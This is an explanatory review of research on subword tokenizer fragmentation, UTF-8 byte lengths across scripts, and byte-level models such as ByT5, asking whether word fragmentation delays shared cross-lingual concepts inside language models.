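# Byte-level and tokenizer-free language models as a test of whether word fragmentation delays shared concepts across languages

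## Word fragmentation and where meaning forms inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all current models read text as subword tokens, which are pieces cut by a separate program called a subword tokenizer. Byte-level models instead read the raw bytes in which computers store text, and other tokenizer-free models read characters or form their own units as they go. Subword tokenizers split a sentence in Odia or Burmese into many more pieces than the same sentence in English. Some researchers suspect that the extra pieces delay the model in reaching meanings that several languages share, because its early layers have to rebuild words first. Tokenizer-free models offer a way to test this.

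### Tokens, layers and internal states

A tokenizer's vocabulary is a fixed list of text pieces, usually tens of thousands or more, that developers settle before they train the network. They usually build the list with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes or characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the list, and repeats until the list reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as single entries, while rare words and words from languages that make up little of the sample stay split into several pieces.

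The network turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 in Meta's Llama 2 7B, and passes these lists through a stack of layers, 32 in that model. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so the numbers at one token depend on the tokens before it. A small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing numbers, and the running total at a position after a given layer is its internal state. An output layer turns the state after the final layer into probabilities for the next token.

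Researchers can read or overwrite a language model's internal state after any layer, which lets them investigate how deep in the model a word's meaning becomes available. Here, a word's formation layer is the earliest layer from which they can reliably read out its concept. Dividing that layer's number by the total number of layers gives its relative depth, which can be compared between models with different numbers of layers.

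### Over-segmentation

Over-segmentation, or fragmentation, means that a tokenizer cuts one language's words into many more pieces than the equivalent English words. In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured it for 111 languages with the tokenizer of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. They tokenized the same texts in every language and divided each token count by the English one. Odia, a language of eastern India, needs about ten times as many tokens as English, although the two versions have similar numbers of characters. Hindi needs over four times as many, even though it has plenty of digital text. Script predicted the ratio better than the amount of resources a language has. Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 officially supports, fragment far more than Māori and Amharic, which it does not.

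Mehta and colleagues trace the excess tokens to the samples developers use to build vocabularies. These samples are mostly Latin-script text, so most of the merges go to Latin pieces. When a script has poor coverage, the tokenizer falls back on the bytes of its characters, and a single letter can then take several tokens, depending on its UTF-8 encoding. Speakers of these languages therefore pay higher fees and get slower responses. It is harder to establish how the extra tokens affect processing inside the network.

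### How a subword model puts a word back together

Early layers are thought to rejoin words that the tokenizer has split, a process called de-tokenization or word assembly. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025), a group led by Nelson Elhage introduced the term "de-tokenization" in 2022 to describe how the first layers of a model they had trained map multi-token words to a single representation of their meaning. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the state at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word in the early to middle layers.

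Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, worked out which parts of the network assemble a word from its pieces. They took English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary, such as "table", and split each into two, such as "ta" and "ble". If assembly succeeds, the model's internal state at the last piece should be close to its state at the intact word. They measured this closeness at layer 30 of 32 with cosine similarity (1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction) and called it canonicity. Canonicity tracks the model's behaviour fairly well. In the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's most likely next token matches that of the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" works almost perfectly. Splitting it into "advance" and "d" fails, and the model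 continues with "raft" or "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

To separate attention from the MLP, Busigin and Pinter built pairs of splits that share one piece. "Po" + "or" assembles well into "poor" (canonicity 0.91), while "err" + "or" assembles badly into "error" (0.48). Because the last piece is the same, the difference must come from the earlier piece, by way of attention. They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another to see what changes. Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the attention output of layer 1 (counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. In 6,254 pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output of layer 1 closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of that layer's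 MLP closed 53%.

Attention in layer 1 first reads the earlier piece and adds a small signal at the last one. This signal depends on which piece came before and points only weakly towards the finished word. The MLP of the same layer then combines the signal with the current piece into something close to the whole word. When Busigin and Pinter scaled the MLP's output up or down, canonicity changed smoothly, and they take this as evidence against the MLP looking up stored words one by one. They also checked whether the effect of attention was specific to split words. On the same measure, the same intervention closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary two-word sequences ("the cat" against "a cat").

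Longer words take more layers, though not in proportion. The middle pieces relay the signal from the first piece, each about one layer later than its neighbour. In Llama 2 7B, 80% of the gap closes by layer 2 for words in two pieces, by layer 5 for three pieces and by layer 6 for six. In other models, the number of layers depends mainly on how the model encodes token order. Busigin and Pinter tested twelve models. Those with rotary encoding, which gives attention access to the distance between tokens, needed 1 to 5 layers for two-piece words, while those that learn a separate vector for each absolute position needed 5 to 10. BLOOM-7B1, which uses a third scheme, reached the threshold at layer 5 for two pieces, layer 10 for three and layer 17 for four, more than halfway through its 30 layers.

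These words are all English, and all exist as single tokens. The method leaves out words that the tokenizer always cuts, because they have no intact version to compare with, and these are the words that matter most in Odia or Burmese. The evidence for other languages is less exact. Mehta and colleagues, whose main aim was to add missing items to a trained model's vocabulary, found that models merge pieces step by step. For example, the tokenizer cuts the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". The state at "ay" stands for "Lay" in the first layer, and the state at "la" stands for the full name in the fifth. They observed this stepwise merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

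### Shared features in the middle layers

Whether assembling words from fragments delays shared concepts depends on which layers hold those concepts. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) found that in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, the neurons most specific to a concept overlap across languages mainly in layers 10 to 17. Early layers also respond to particular concepts, probably because of shared subwords, but this does not align the languages. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found that languages share representations of grammar too, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*.

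Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, studied word assembly and shared meanings in the same models. They trained four 12-layer GPT-2-style models, with about 178 million parameters each, on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the text, depending on the model, and the other languages split the rest equally. They also trained a fifth 12-layer model on no English, and four 4-layer models on translated short stories. They used Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as an outside comparison.

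Their instrument, the cross-layer transcoder, is a second network that learns to reproduce what the model's MLPs compute. It does so through a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and a feature that it reads at one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and of every later one. This makes it possible to draw a graph of which features lead to which, up to the predicted word. To find out how multilingual a feature is, Harrasse and colleagues counted the sequences in each language on which it is active, turned the counts into shares *p*, one per language, and computed the entropy

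H = −Σ *p* log *p*

over the five languages. After rescaling, a feature that responds to a single language scores 0 and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In the 12-layer models, the average score is low in the early layers, rises in the middle and falls again towards the output, whatever the share of English. In the model without English, the score peaks at layers 5 and 6, so the shared middle does not need English as its centre. The 4-layer models show no such rise and fall, which suggests that a network needs some minimum depth for the stages to separate.

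Arabic stands out in the earliest layers. Its words arrive in small fragments, which features in layers 0 to 3 join together. Harrasse and colleagues say the tokenizer is biased towards English and forces early layers to specialize in word reassembly. This claim needs qualifying, because they trained the tokenizer on equal numbers of tokens from each of the five languages. In their appendix, they find that it allocates its vocabulary fairly and attribute the fragmentation to properties of Arabic. Arabic takes 1.97 tokens per word against 1.53 for English, and by their count 89% of the Arabic pieces carry no meaning of their own, against 58% of the English ones. The English word "reading" splits into "read" and "ing", while the Arabic for "radar", *al-radar*, splits into "al-r", "ad" and "ar". All of their models use this one tokenizer, so the study cannot show what a different one would have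 changed.

Despite fragmentation, Arabic reaches the shared features at layers 5 and 6, like the other languages. The more heavily a language's words are fragmented, the weaker the connection from its tokens to the features that lead to the right answer (a correlation of −0.82). However, when the tokenizer kept words whole, the first layer sometimes already linked words with the same meaning in different languages, which is some reason to think that fragmentation delays this linking to later layers.

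Harrasse and colleagues also fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on Arabic, German and Chinese, and retrained the transcoder on each fine-tuned model to see which features had changed. Most of the change was in the last layers. They then examined the changed features with the logit lens, which reads an intermediate state through the output layer as if it were the final one. The early layers had become better at assembling words in Arabic and German, but fragmentation increased in Chinese. They suspect that the model memorizes patterns in Chinese but learns more general rules for Arabic and German. This interpretation is based on only three languages in one small model.

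### The delay hypothesis

The delay hypothesis is that word assembly pushes back the formation layer in over-segmented languages. In English, the early layers would have little to rebuild, and a word's concept could join the shared representation soon after. In Odia, the same layers would still be joining fragments, so the concept would form at a greater relative depth and leave fewer layers to use it. The hypothesis requires three things. First, assembly must take longer when there are more pieces, which Busigin and Pinter showed for English words. Second, the shared concept must wait until assembly is done, which none of these studies has demonstrated, and a network might well begin to form a concept from half a word. Third, the lag must persist into the middle layers, and the Arabic result is evidence against this, at least for mild fragmentation in a 12-layer model. Even if all three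 hold, the depth of assembly grows more slowly than the number of pieces in most models, so ten times the tokens should not cause close to ten times the delay.

### Rival causes, and what each predicts without a vocabulary

The model's vocabulary, the script, the amount of training text and the structure of the language could each make meaning form at a later layer, so a late formation layer alone would not show that the vocabulary is the cause. A model without a vocabulary helps because it removes only that one possible cause.

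*Alignment without Transfer* (von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu, 2026) provides the best evidence that the vocabulary matters. They trained 39 models with a billion parameters and 16 layers, each on one language or on English plus one other, and varied only the tokenizer. Every tokenizer had 64,000 entries, shared among 419, 20, five or two languages, so each language's portion varied. They measured alignment as the share of sentences whose internal state is closer to that of their true translation than to that of any other sentence. For English and German, alignment first reached 0.90 at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer, and at layers 12, 11 and 10 with the 20-, five- and two-language tokenizers. The logit lens also recovered the answers to factual questions at earlier layers when the tokenizer covered fewer languages. Part of this could be a side effect of better models, because a better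 tokenizer fits more text into the same number of training tokens, but about three quarters of the effect on alignment remained when they compared models of equal quality. Chinese did not follow the pattern throughout, as its alignment was lower with the two-language tokenizer than with the five-language one. They also trained each configuration only once, and measured whole sentences, not words.

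If the vocabulary is the whole cause, a model without one should form concepts at the same relative depth in every language. But a byte-level model also receives English words one letter at a time, so the gap between languages may close because English concepts form later, while Odia concepts form no earlier than before. A test therefore has to report the depth for each language as well as the difference between them.

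Von Rad and colleagues found that adding English text to the training data helped French, made little difference to German and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same under all four tokenizers, so a fairer vocabulary did not remove the differences. With only two language pairs that share a script and two that don't, they cannot separate the effect of script from the effects of the particular languages, but script is an obvious candidate. In *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, a survey of the causes of such gaps, Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out that the same content takes more bytes in some scripts than in others. They conclude that tokenizer-free models reduce the disparities but do not eliminate them, since the longer sequences remain. If so, the gap should be smaller in a byte model but still present, with languages ranked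 by the number of bytes in a typical word. Work on English makes this somewhat plausible. When Busigin and Pinter varied only the middle piece of a three-piece word, assembly was mostly complete by layer 3; when they varied the first piece, it took until layer 5. The distance that information has to travel within a word affects the depth at which the word is assembled, and more bytes make that distance longer.

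The effect of training data is harder to isolate, because the amount depends partly on the tokenizer. If developers give each language the same number of tokens, a fragmented language gets less actual text. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that such languages lag behind, but that scaling the training data by the number of bytes each language needs for its text removes the gap. This result concerns overall performance and may not apply to depth. Harrasse and colleagues give a more direct example from inside two models with the same tokenizer. On a prompt asking for the opposite of "men", the Arabic circuit lacked the group of features for men and women when English made up 90% of the training text, but had it when English made up 50%. If the amount of data explains the gap, removing the tokenizer will change little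 while the training mixture stays the same. In that case, the gap in a byte model will follow each language's share of the training text, and it will close when the languages get equal amounts of content, with or without a tokenizer.

Finally, some languages pack a whole phrase into one inflected word while others rely on word order, and a concept might take longer to emerge from one structure than from another. Shani and colleagues think that structure rarely explains the gaps alone and mostly acts through the tokenizer, which breaks up endings that carry grammatical information. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models that each learned a single language and finds the layer at which an English model and a foreign one match best. That layer was 8 for French, a close relative of English, but also for Chinese and Arabic, and it was 6 for Russian. Across 36 language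 pairs, the best-matching layer correlated only weakly with linguistic distance. This is weak evidence against structure as a major cause, because the best-matching layer is not the same as the first layer at which a concept appears. If structure did matter, a byte model would still form concepts at different depths for two languages with the same script and equal training data, and the difference would depend on their grammar.

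Comparing Odia with English cannot separate these causes, because Odia has a multi-byte script, little training text and few vocabulary entries. Better comparisons hold some of these constant. Many people write South Asian languages in Latin letters as well as in the native script, so the same Hindi sentence can be compared in a long byte form (Devanagari) and a short one (Latin), with the grammar unchanged. If a byte model formed the concept later from the Devanagari version, that would suggest byte length is the cause, provided the model had seen comparable amounts of text in both scripts.

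## How UTF-8 gives different languages different numbers of bytes

Byte-level models have no vocabulary built from mostly Latin-script text, but they still process the same sentence as many more units in Hindi than in English. This is because UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes, uses one byte for an English letter and up to four for other characters.

### One word in four languages

Unicode, the international standard for text, assigns a number, or code point, to every character and to some parts of characters, such as vowel signs. UTF-8 stores small numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. Unaccented Latin letters have code points below 128 and take one byte each. Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew letters take two. Devanagari (the script of Hindi), Thai and most Chinese characters take three, while most emoji and some rare Chinese characters take four. The word for "water" comes out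 as follows:

| Language | Word | Code points | Bytes (in hexadecimal) | Number of bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | water | 5 | 77 61 74 65 72 | 5 |
| Russian | вода | 4 | D0 B2 D0 BE D0 B4 D0 B0 | 8 |
| Chinese | 水 | 1 | E6 B0 B4 | 3 |
| Hindi | पानी | 4 | E0 A4 AA E0 A4 BE E0 A4 A8 E0 A5 80 | 12 |

The Hindi word पानी ("water") looks like two characters to a reader, each a consonant with a vowel sign attached. Unicode has separate code points for the consonants and vowel signs, so the word has four, and UTF-8 encodes each in three bytes. A byte-level model therefore has to build the word from 12 bytes, compared with 5 for English "water" and 3 for Chinese 水.

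The first two bytes of each three-byte Hindi code hold very little information. The first byte of any three-byte code starts with the bits 1110, and the other two start with 10. These markers take up 8 of the 24 bits and leave 16 for the code point. Devanagari occupies only 128 consecutive code points, so the first byte is always E0 and the second is always A4 or A5. Seven bits are enough to tell these code points apart, the same as for English letters. On this count, पानी holds at most 28 bits in its 12 bytes, and "water" at most 35 bits in its 5. Chinese characters can hold more, because their main block has 20,992 characters and needs more than 14 bits to tell them apart.

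Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, measured how many bytes the same content takes in 1,155 languages. They call a language's ratio to English the byte premium. It equals the relative number of bytes per character multiplied by the relative number of characters needed for the same content. Chinese characters take many bytes, but the language needs few of them, so its total is close to that of English. Burmese has a premium of 5.10 and Georgian 4.34. The premium depends on the text, and for Burmese it is nearer 3.5 on FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in 204 languages.

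Dropping the tokenizer shrinks the gap in sequence length, though mainly by making English longer. Kim (2026), in *The Right Byte First*, counted input units in 17 languages that use Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari, Burmese and Thai. With Qwen3's tokenizer, these languages take 1.28 tokens per code point and English takes 0.21, a ratio of 6.1. In UTF-8, they take 2.71 bytes per code point and English takes 1.00, a ratio of 2.7. Switching to bytes therefore makes English sequences almost five times as long and the Brahmic-script sequences about twice as long.

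### Predictable bytes

A language's length in bytes overstates how much a model has to process, because many of the extra bytes are redundant. When Arnett and colleagues compressed their texts with gzip, a premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7. *A Pilot Study of Autocompleting Tokenizers* (2026) describes a method for removing bytes that are easy to predict from their context. In Russian text, it removed 54% of lead bytes (those that begin a multi-byte character) and 42% of the continuation bytes that follow them, but only 12% of unaccented Latin (ASCII) letters. In Chinese, it removed continuation bytes much more often than lead bytes.

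Jang, Arnett and Blevins (2026), in *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?*, tested whether the extra length hurts a model. They compared 16 encodings on Chinese, Korean, Tamil and Georgian. Not every encoding suits every language, so they trained a small model from scratch for each of 38 combinations. All the models for a language were trained on one pass through the same text, about six billion characters. Some encodings used a single unit for each character, and the finest split it into two-bit units. Chinese and Korean models did significantly better with shorter encodings. Tamil and Georgian models did about equally well with every encoding, although the longest was about eight times the length of the shortest in Tamil and seven times in Georgian.

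Jang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how much a single character means. A Chinese character or a Korean syllable carries a lot of information, while a Tamil or Georgian letter carries little on its own. The possible first bytes in each script fit this explanation. A three-byte Chinese character can start with any of six bytes and a Korean syllable with any of four, but Tamil and Georgian letters have only one possible first byte each.

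This complicates the prediction that a byte model will form concepts later in languages whose words take more bytes. If the model needs little computation to process predictable bytes, it might form the meaning of a Tamil word no later than that of a much shorter English word. But the experiment measured how well the models predict text, so it doesn't show whether they need more layers to process longer encodings.

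Predictable bytes also distort bits per byte (BPB), a common score for language models. BPB is a model's total prediction loss on a text divided by the text's length in bytes, so a language with many predictable bytes gets a misleadingly good score. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) plots BPB for six languages and notes that the height of each curve reflects the encoding as well as the language.

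### Recoding text by morpheme

Several groups have tried to fix the encoding itself. In *MYTE*, Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues (2024) replaced much of UTF-8 with codes for morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "read" and "ing". They assumed that translations of a sentence contain similar numbers of morphemes even when they differ in number of characters. To find the morphemes, they ran Morfessor, a program that needs no labelled data, on word lists from 99 languages. They kept about 4,096 morphemes for each language, regardless of how much text was available.

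To make room for the new codes among the 256 byte values, Limisiewicz and colleagues reused the 26 values that stand for capital letters. One of these now marks the next letter as a capital. The others introduce morphemes, with different values for different groups of scripts. Within each group, the 64 morphemes that Morfessor scored highest get two-byte codes, the next 4,096 get three-byte codes, and the rest get four-byte codes. Text that matches no morpheme stays in UTF-8.

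On FLORES-200, the average Hindi sentence shrinks from 333 bytes to 162, the Russian from 257 to 143 and the Burmese from 460 to 136. English shrinks from 131 to 109, and Chinese barely changes (119 to 118). For the language with the longest sentences relative to English, the ratio falls from 3.5 to 1.7. The method does not shorten text in scripts outside its inventory. Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, stays the same length, so its ratio to English rises as English gets shorter.

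Limisiewicz and colleagues then trained a model called MyT5 on these codes and compared it with their own retraining of ByT5, Google's byte-level model. BPB would favour long encodings, so they divided the loss on each sentence by the length of its English version in UTF-8. At the largest size, 1.23 billion parameters, MyT5 averaged 4.6 bits per English byte and ByT5 13.4. The size of this gain is doubtful. On Hindi, ByT5 scored between 15.8 and 23.8, depending on model size. A model that gave all 256 byte values equal probability would score about 20. ByT5 also got worse at English as it grew, from 2.6 at the smallest size to 6.8 at the largest. Both models learned to fill in missing spans of text, which may make them poor at predicting a whole sentence, and this may affect MyT5 less. On practical tasks in languages with little data, the two were close in translation and in finding names.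 MyT5 was two points better at answering questions and more than five points worse at turning sentences into structured commands.

MYTE is also a poor test of the delay hypothesis. The model still reads 256 byte values, but a list of morphemes fixed before training determines how words break up. If concepts formed earlier in Hindi with MYTE than with UTF-8, the cause could be either the shorter byte sequences or the predefined morphemes.

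### Switching between UTF-8 and UTF-16

*Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) shortens the text without a list of words or morphemes by combining UTF-8 with UTF-16, another standard encoding. A three-byte UTF-8 character carries 16 useful bits, which UTF-16 fits into two bytes because its two-byte codes have no marker bits. Using UTF-16 for everything would double the length of English, because it has no one-byte codes. The method therefore keeps UTF-8 for each character that needs one or two bytes and uses UTF-16 for the rest. Each encoding has its own set of 256 symbols, for 512 in total, so the decoder can tell them apart without extra markers. पानी then takes 8 symbols and 水 takes 2, while "water" stays at 5 and вода at 8.

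Of the languages in FLORES-200, 39 are written mostly in three-byte characters. Their sentences became 29% to 33% shorter, and no language's sentences became longer. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every language has the same ratio to English, fell from 0.2077 to 0.1500. Kim and Jung also combined the method with MYTE by using it for the characters that MYTE leaves in UTF-8. The average length for a group of seven languages, including Santali, then fell from 349 symbols to 248. This was still more than twice the length for English, which stayed at 109.

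Kim and Jung trained language models, but with subword vocabularies built from the new symbols. These models performed about as well as those built on UTF-8, with some small differences favoring each. The only known gain for byte-level models is therefore shorter sequences, and nobody has yet shown that this improves the models or changes where their concepts form.

### Which byte comes first

Some byte models group neighbouring bytes into patches, for example by starting a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict. Others train a small network, called a boundary predictor, to choose where each patch ends. Kim examined what this network can determine if it sees only one byte ahead. After प in पानी, the next code point is the vowel sign ा, which belongs to the same written character. After प in पनीर ("paneer"), it is the letter न, which starts a new one. Both code points begin with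 the byte E0, so the predictor has to make the same decision after प in both words, however long it is trained.

Kim and Jung's encoding avoids this problem by storing the two UTF-16 bytes in reverse order, with the more informative one first. The vowel sign then begins with 3E and the letter with 28. To separate the effect of byte order from that of length, Kim also tested a version with the same length and the usual order. Small predictors learned to find the boundaries between written characters in the 17 Brahmic-script languages, and Kim scored them by the average of their missed-boundary and false-boundary rates. With one symbol of lookahead, the error was 8.76% in UTF-8, 8.62% in the version with the usual order and 0.06% in Kim and Jung's encoding. The UTF-8 error fell to 0.20% once the predictor could see all three bytes of the next code point, because UTF-8 contains the same information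 but places it too late for a predictor that looks one byte ahead.

In Korean and Chinese, every code point in the test sentences is a complete character, so finding characters is trivial. Kim instead trained small networks to predict where a subword tokenizer cuts between characters. Compared with UTF-8, the reordered encoding reduced errors by 73% in Korean and 35% in Chinese, again with one symbol of lookahead. In eight more languages with other scripts, the reduction ranged from 67% in Japanese to 99.6% in Hindi. Kim trained these networks on their own and did not build them into a full language model. If a patch ends in the wrong place, the main layers could still have to assemble some words, so a byte model's results for Hindi may partly depend on how much text its predictor can use.

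### Tokens, bytes and pixels on the same sentences

Shorter input is only useful if the model keeps what it needs from it. Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott (2026), in *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings*, compared subword tokens, UTF-8 bytes and pixels (images of the written text) on identical content. They used 1,004 sentences that humans had translated into many languages, of which they chose 13, written in five scripts. For each group of languages, they trained a new tokenizer on matching Bible translations. A small network read each sentence and compressed it into a single list of numbers, whose length they varied from 256 down to 1. This limit kept encodings with more input positions from carrying more information forward. They then tested what information the list retained.

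A Hindi sentence takes 2.59 times as many bytes as the same sentence in English, and a Chinese sentence takes 0.94 times as many. Chinese needs 1.71 times as many tokens as English, even with a tokenizer trained on Chinese alone. Length did not predict which encoding worked best. Pixels were generally best for recovering the exact sentence, and tokens for identifying its topic. Bytes were best for finding a sentence's translation among the 204 test sentences, the task closest to shared meaning. With 256 numbers, byte models ranked the right translation first 45% of the time among five Latin-script languages and 47% among five Cyrillic ones, compared with 27% and 34% for tokens.

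The byte models' advantage almost disappeared when the five languages each had a different script. Byte models then succeeded 15% of the time and token models 14%, and the byte models needed 4.2 times as much computation to train. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that byte models match translations partly through shared letters, as in Russian and Ukrainian words with similar spellings. A byte model could therefore appear to align two languages early because their words share bytes, so comparisons across scripts, such as English with Hindi, are safer evidence of shared meaning. The networks had at most 13.8 million parameters and 701 training sentences per language, so the results are weak evidence of how well a large pretrained model would align languages.

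### What 256 symbols equalize

A model with a symbol for every byte value can represent any text in any language without depending on rare subword tokens, but some byte values can still be rare in training. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) tested a model that had seen only one four-byte character in training, an emoji. Given the first byte of an unfamiliar four-byte Chinese character, the model produced the bytes of that emoji in all 43 samples. It handled three-byte Chinese characters it had never seen about as well as common ones. Most scripts with long encodings, including Devanagari and Burmese, use three bytes per character.

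Words still take different numbers of bytes in different languages, which affects the training data as well as the input. Arnett and colleagues estimate that a gigabyte of Georgian holds as much content as about 230 megabytes of English.

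## Models with fixed input units: ByT5, CANINE and MEGABYTE

Without a tokenizer to shorten the text, a model has to handle 5 bytes for "water" and 12 for the Hindi पानी. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers tried three ways of doing this. ByT5 runs every byte through all of its layers, despite the extra computation. CANINE reads characters and merges each run of four into one unit. MEGABYTE merges each run of eight bytes. In all three, unit boundaries depend only on position in the text.

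ByT5, CANINE and MEGABYTE matter here because ByT5 has a close subword counterpart, mT5, and because fixed units make it easy to work out which languages' words a model splits. Otherwise, they are now mostly of historical interest, since newer byte models determine their own units. None of the three original papers examined the layer where a concept forms.

### ByT5: one position for every byte

Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) based *ByT5* on mT5, Google's multilingual subword model, and changed as little as they could. In both models, an encoder processes the whole input at once through a stack of layers, so each position can attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. A decoder then writes the output one unit at a time, using the encoder's final states.

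ByT5 first changed mT5's input. mT5 cuts text with SentencePiece, a common subword tokenizer, and stores a list of numbers for every entry in its vocabulary. ByT5 stores one list for each of the 256 byte values and three for special symbols, such as the end of a sentence. The smallest mT5 has 300 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and 85% of them belong to the vocabulary and the matching output layer. In the smallest ByT5, the share is 0.3%. Xue and colleagues used the freed parameters to widen the layers, so each ByT5 model has as many parameters as the mT5 model of the same name.

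With so few entries, unrelated letters have to share them. The Cyrillic letter И is D0 98 in UTF-8 and the Devanagari letter घ is E0 A4 98. Both end in the same byte, so the model has to use the earlier bytes to tell them apart. *Are Character-level Translations Worth the Wait?* (2023), which compares ByT5 with mT5 on translation, reports that training only on Russian to English made translation from languages in other multi-byte scripts much worse, and names the shared bytes as a likely cause.

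The second change was to the training task, in which both models learn to restore removed spans of text. In mT5, a span averages three tokens. Xue and colleagues expected an average of three bytes to be too easy, since the model would often only have to complete a word, so they chose 20 for ByT5. They also tried 3 and 40. Twenty worked best for classification, and 40 for answering questions and writing summaries. Twenty bytes hold three or four English words but only about seven Devanagari characters, so the model restores less content at a time in Hindi than in English.

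The third change was to make the encoder three times as deep as the decoder, whereas mT5's are equally deep. The total number of layers stayed the same. To test this, Xue and colleagues trained three byte models with layers the same width as those of mT5-Large. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model with 36 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers scored 78.3%. An even split of 24 and 24 scored 75.4%, and the reverse, 12 and 36, scored 73.5%, although both had more parameters. The subword model also gained from a deeper encoder, but only by 0.4 points, compared with 2.9 for the byte model.

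Xue and colleagues suspect that the encoder has to make up for the missing vocabulary table. Its layers would learn a "soft lexicon" that links spellings to meanings, which the subword model can partly look up. We would expect this if assembling words takes layers and smaller pieces take more of them. However, it is an inference from benchmark scores, and it is not evidence about differences between languages, because ByT5 also reads English one letter at a time. Researchers have since probed ByT5's layers directly.

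### How well ByT5 and mT5 match

Comparing ByT5 with mT5 comes closest to a controlled test of how a subword vocabulary affects a large multilingual model. Both come in the same five sizes, from 300 million to 12.9 billion parameters. Both were trained for a million steps on mC4, a collection of web text in over 100 languages, with the same number of units in each step.

The match is imperfect for questions about depth. ByT5-Large has 36 encoder layers and mT5-Large has 24, so layer 12 in ByT5-Large is at the same relative depth as layer 8 in mT5-Large. Comparing layers by relative depth solves part of the problem, but a concept that forms a third of the way up both encoders has still taken four more layers to form in ByT5-Large, and those layers are wider.

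ByT5 was also trained on about a quarter as much text as mT5, because both models processed the same number of units and an mT5 token holds 4.1 bytes on average across the training mixture. Xue and colleagues note that ByT5 does well despite this, and suggest that byte models may learn more from the same data. The gap varies by language, since an mT5 token holds 2.5 bytes in Maltese and 9.0 in Khmer. If each language kept its share of the training sequences, mT5 was trained on 2.5 times as much Maltese text as ByT5 and nine times as much Khmer.

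### What changed for each language

Xue and colleagues compared the pair on six tasks from XTREME, a collection of multilingual tests. They fine-tuned each model, or trained it further on labelled examples of the task, in two settings. In one, the examples covered every test language. In the other, called zero-shot transfer, the examples were only in English, and the model had to apply what it learned to the other languages. The table shows one task from each setting. TyDi QA asks the model to find the answer to a question in a passage. It is scored by F1, which combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. XNLI scores are percentages correct.

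| Size | Parameters | Encoder + decoder layers, mT5 | Encoder + decoder layers, ByT5 | TyDi QA, examples in every language (mT5 / ByT5) | XNLI, English examples only (mT5 / ByT5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300M | 8 + 8 | 12 + 4 | 75.9 / 82.6 | 67.5 / 69.1 |
| Base | 582M | 12 + 12 | 18 + 6 | 81.7 / 86.4 | 75.4 / 75.4 |
| Large | 1.23B | 24 + 24 | 36 + 12 | 85.3 / 87.7 | 81.1 / 79.7 |
| XL | 3.74B | 24 + 24 | 36 + 12 | 87.6 / 88.0 | 82.9 / 82.2 |
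| XXL | 12.9B | 24 + 24 | 36 + 12 | 88.7 / 89.4 | 85.0 / 83.7 |

When fine-tuned on examples in every language, ByT5 did better than mT5 at every size, both on TyDi QA and on finding names in text. Its lead on TyDi QA fell from 6.7 points at the smallest size to 0.7 at the largest. When fine-tuned only on English examples, ByT5 led on XNLI at the smallest size, tied at the next and trailed from 1.23 billion parameters upwards. In the same setting, it led on finding names up to the Large size and trailed at the two largest.

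Zero-shot transfer bears most directly on whether models share concepts across languages, because a model can apply what it learned in English to Thai only if it represents the two languages in similar ways. ByT5's zero-shot results don't suggest that removing the vocabulary makes large models share more. ByT5 leads at small sizes, probably because mT5 wastes parameters on its vocabulary, as Xue and colleagues suspect. Each vocabulary entry is used only when its token appears, and the waste is greatest in the smallest model. Xue and colleagues give zero-shot results little weight because developers can usually translate English examples by machine. When they used such translations, ByT5 was ahead at small sizes and the results were mixed at larger ones.

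The ByT5 paper also compared the two Large models in each language. Languages with many word endings, such as Turkish, did not gain the most from losing the fixed vocabulary, as the paper had suggested they might. Nor was there a robust pattern by language family, script, character set size or amount of data. ByT5 was ahead in every language on TyDi QA, and mT5 was consistently ahead on XNLI. The one notable trend followed the compression rate, the number of bytes per SentencePiece token. mT5 tended to do better in languages with a high rate, such as Thai and Telugu, and ByT5 in languages with a low rate, such as Indonesian and Vietnamese.

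The byte model gains most where the tokenizer shortens text least, but this may not show that fragmentation matters, because the compression rate counts bytes, not characters. Khmer has the highest rate, at 9 bytes per token, and Maltese has the lowest, at 2.5. In characters, tokens are about the same length in both languages, at about three in Khmer and two or three in Maltese. The trend could also come from the training budget, since ByT5 probably saw the least text, relative to mT5, in the languages with the highest rates.

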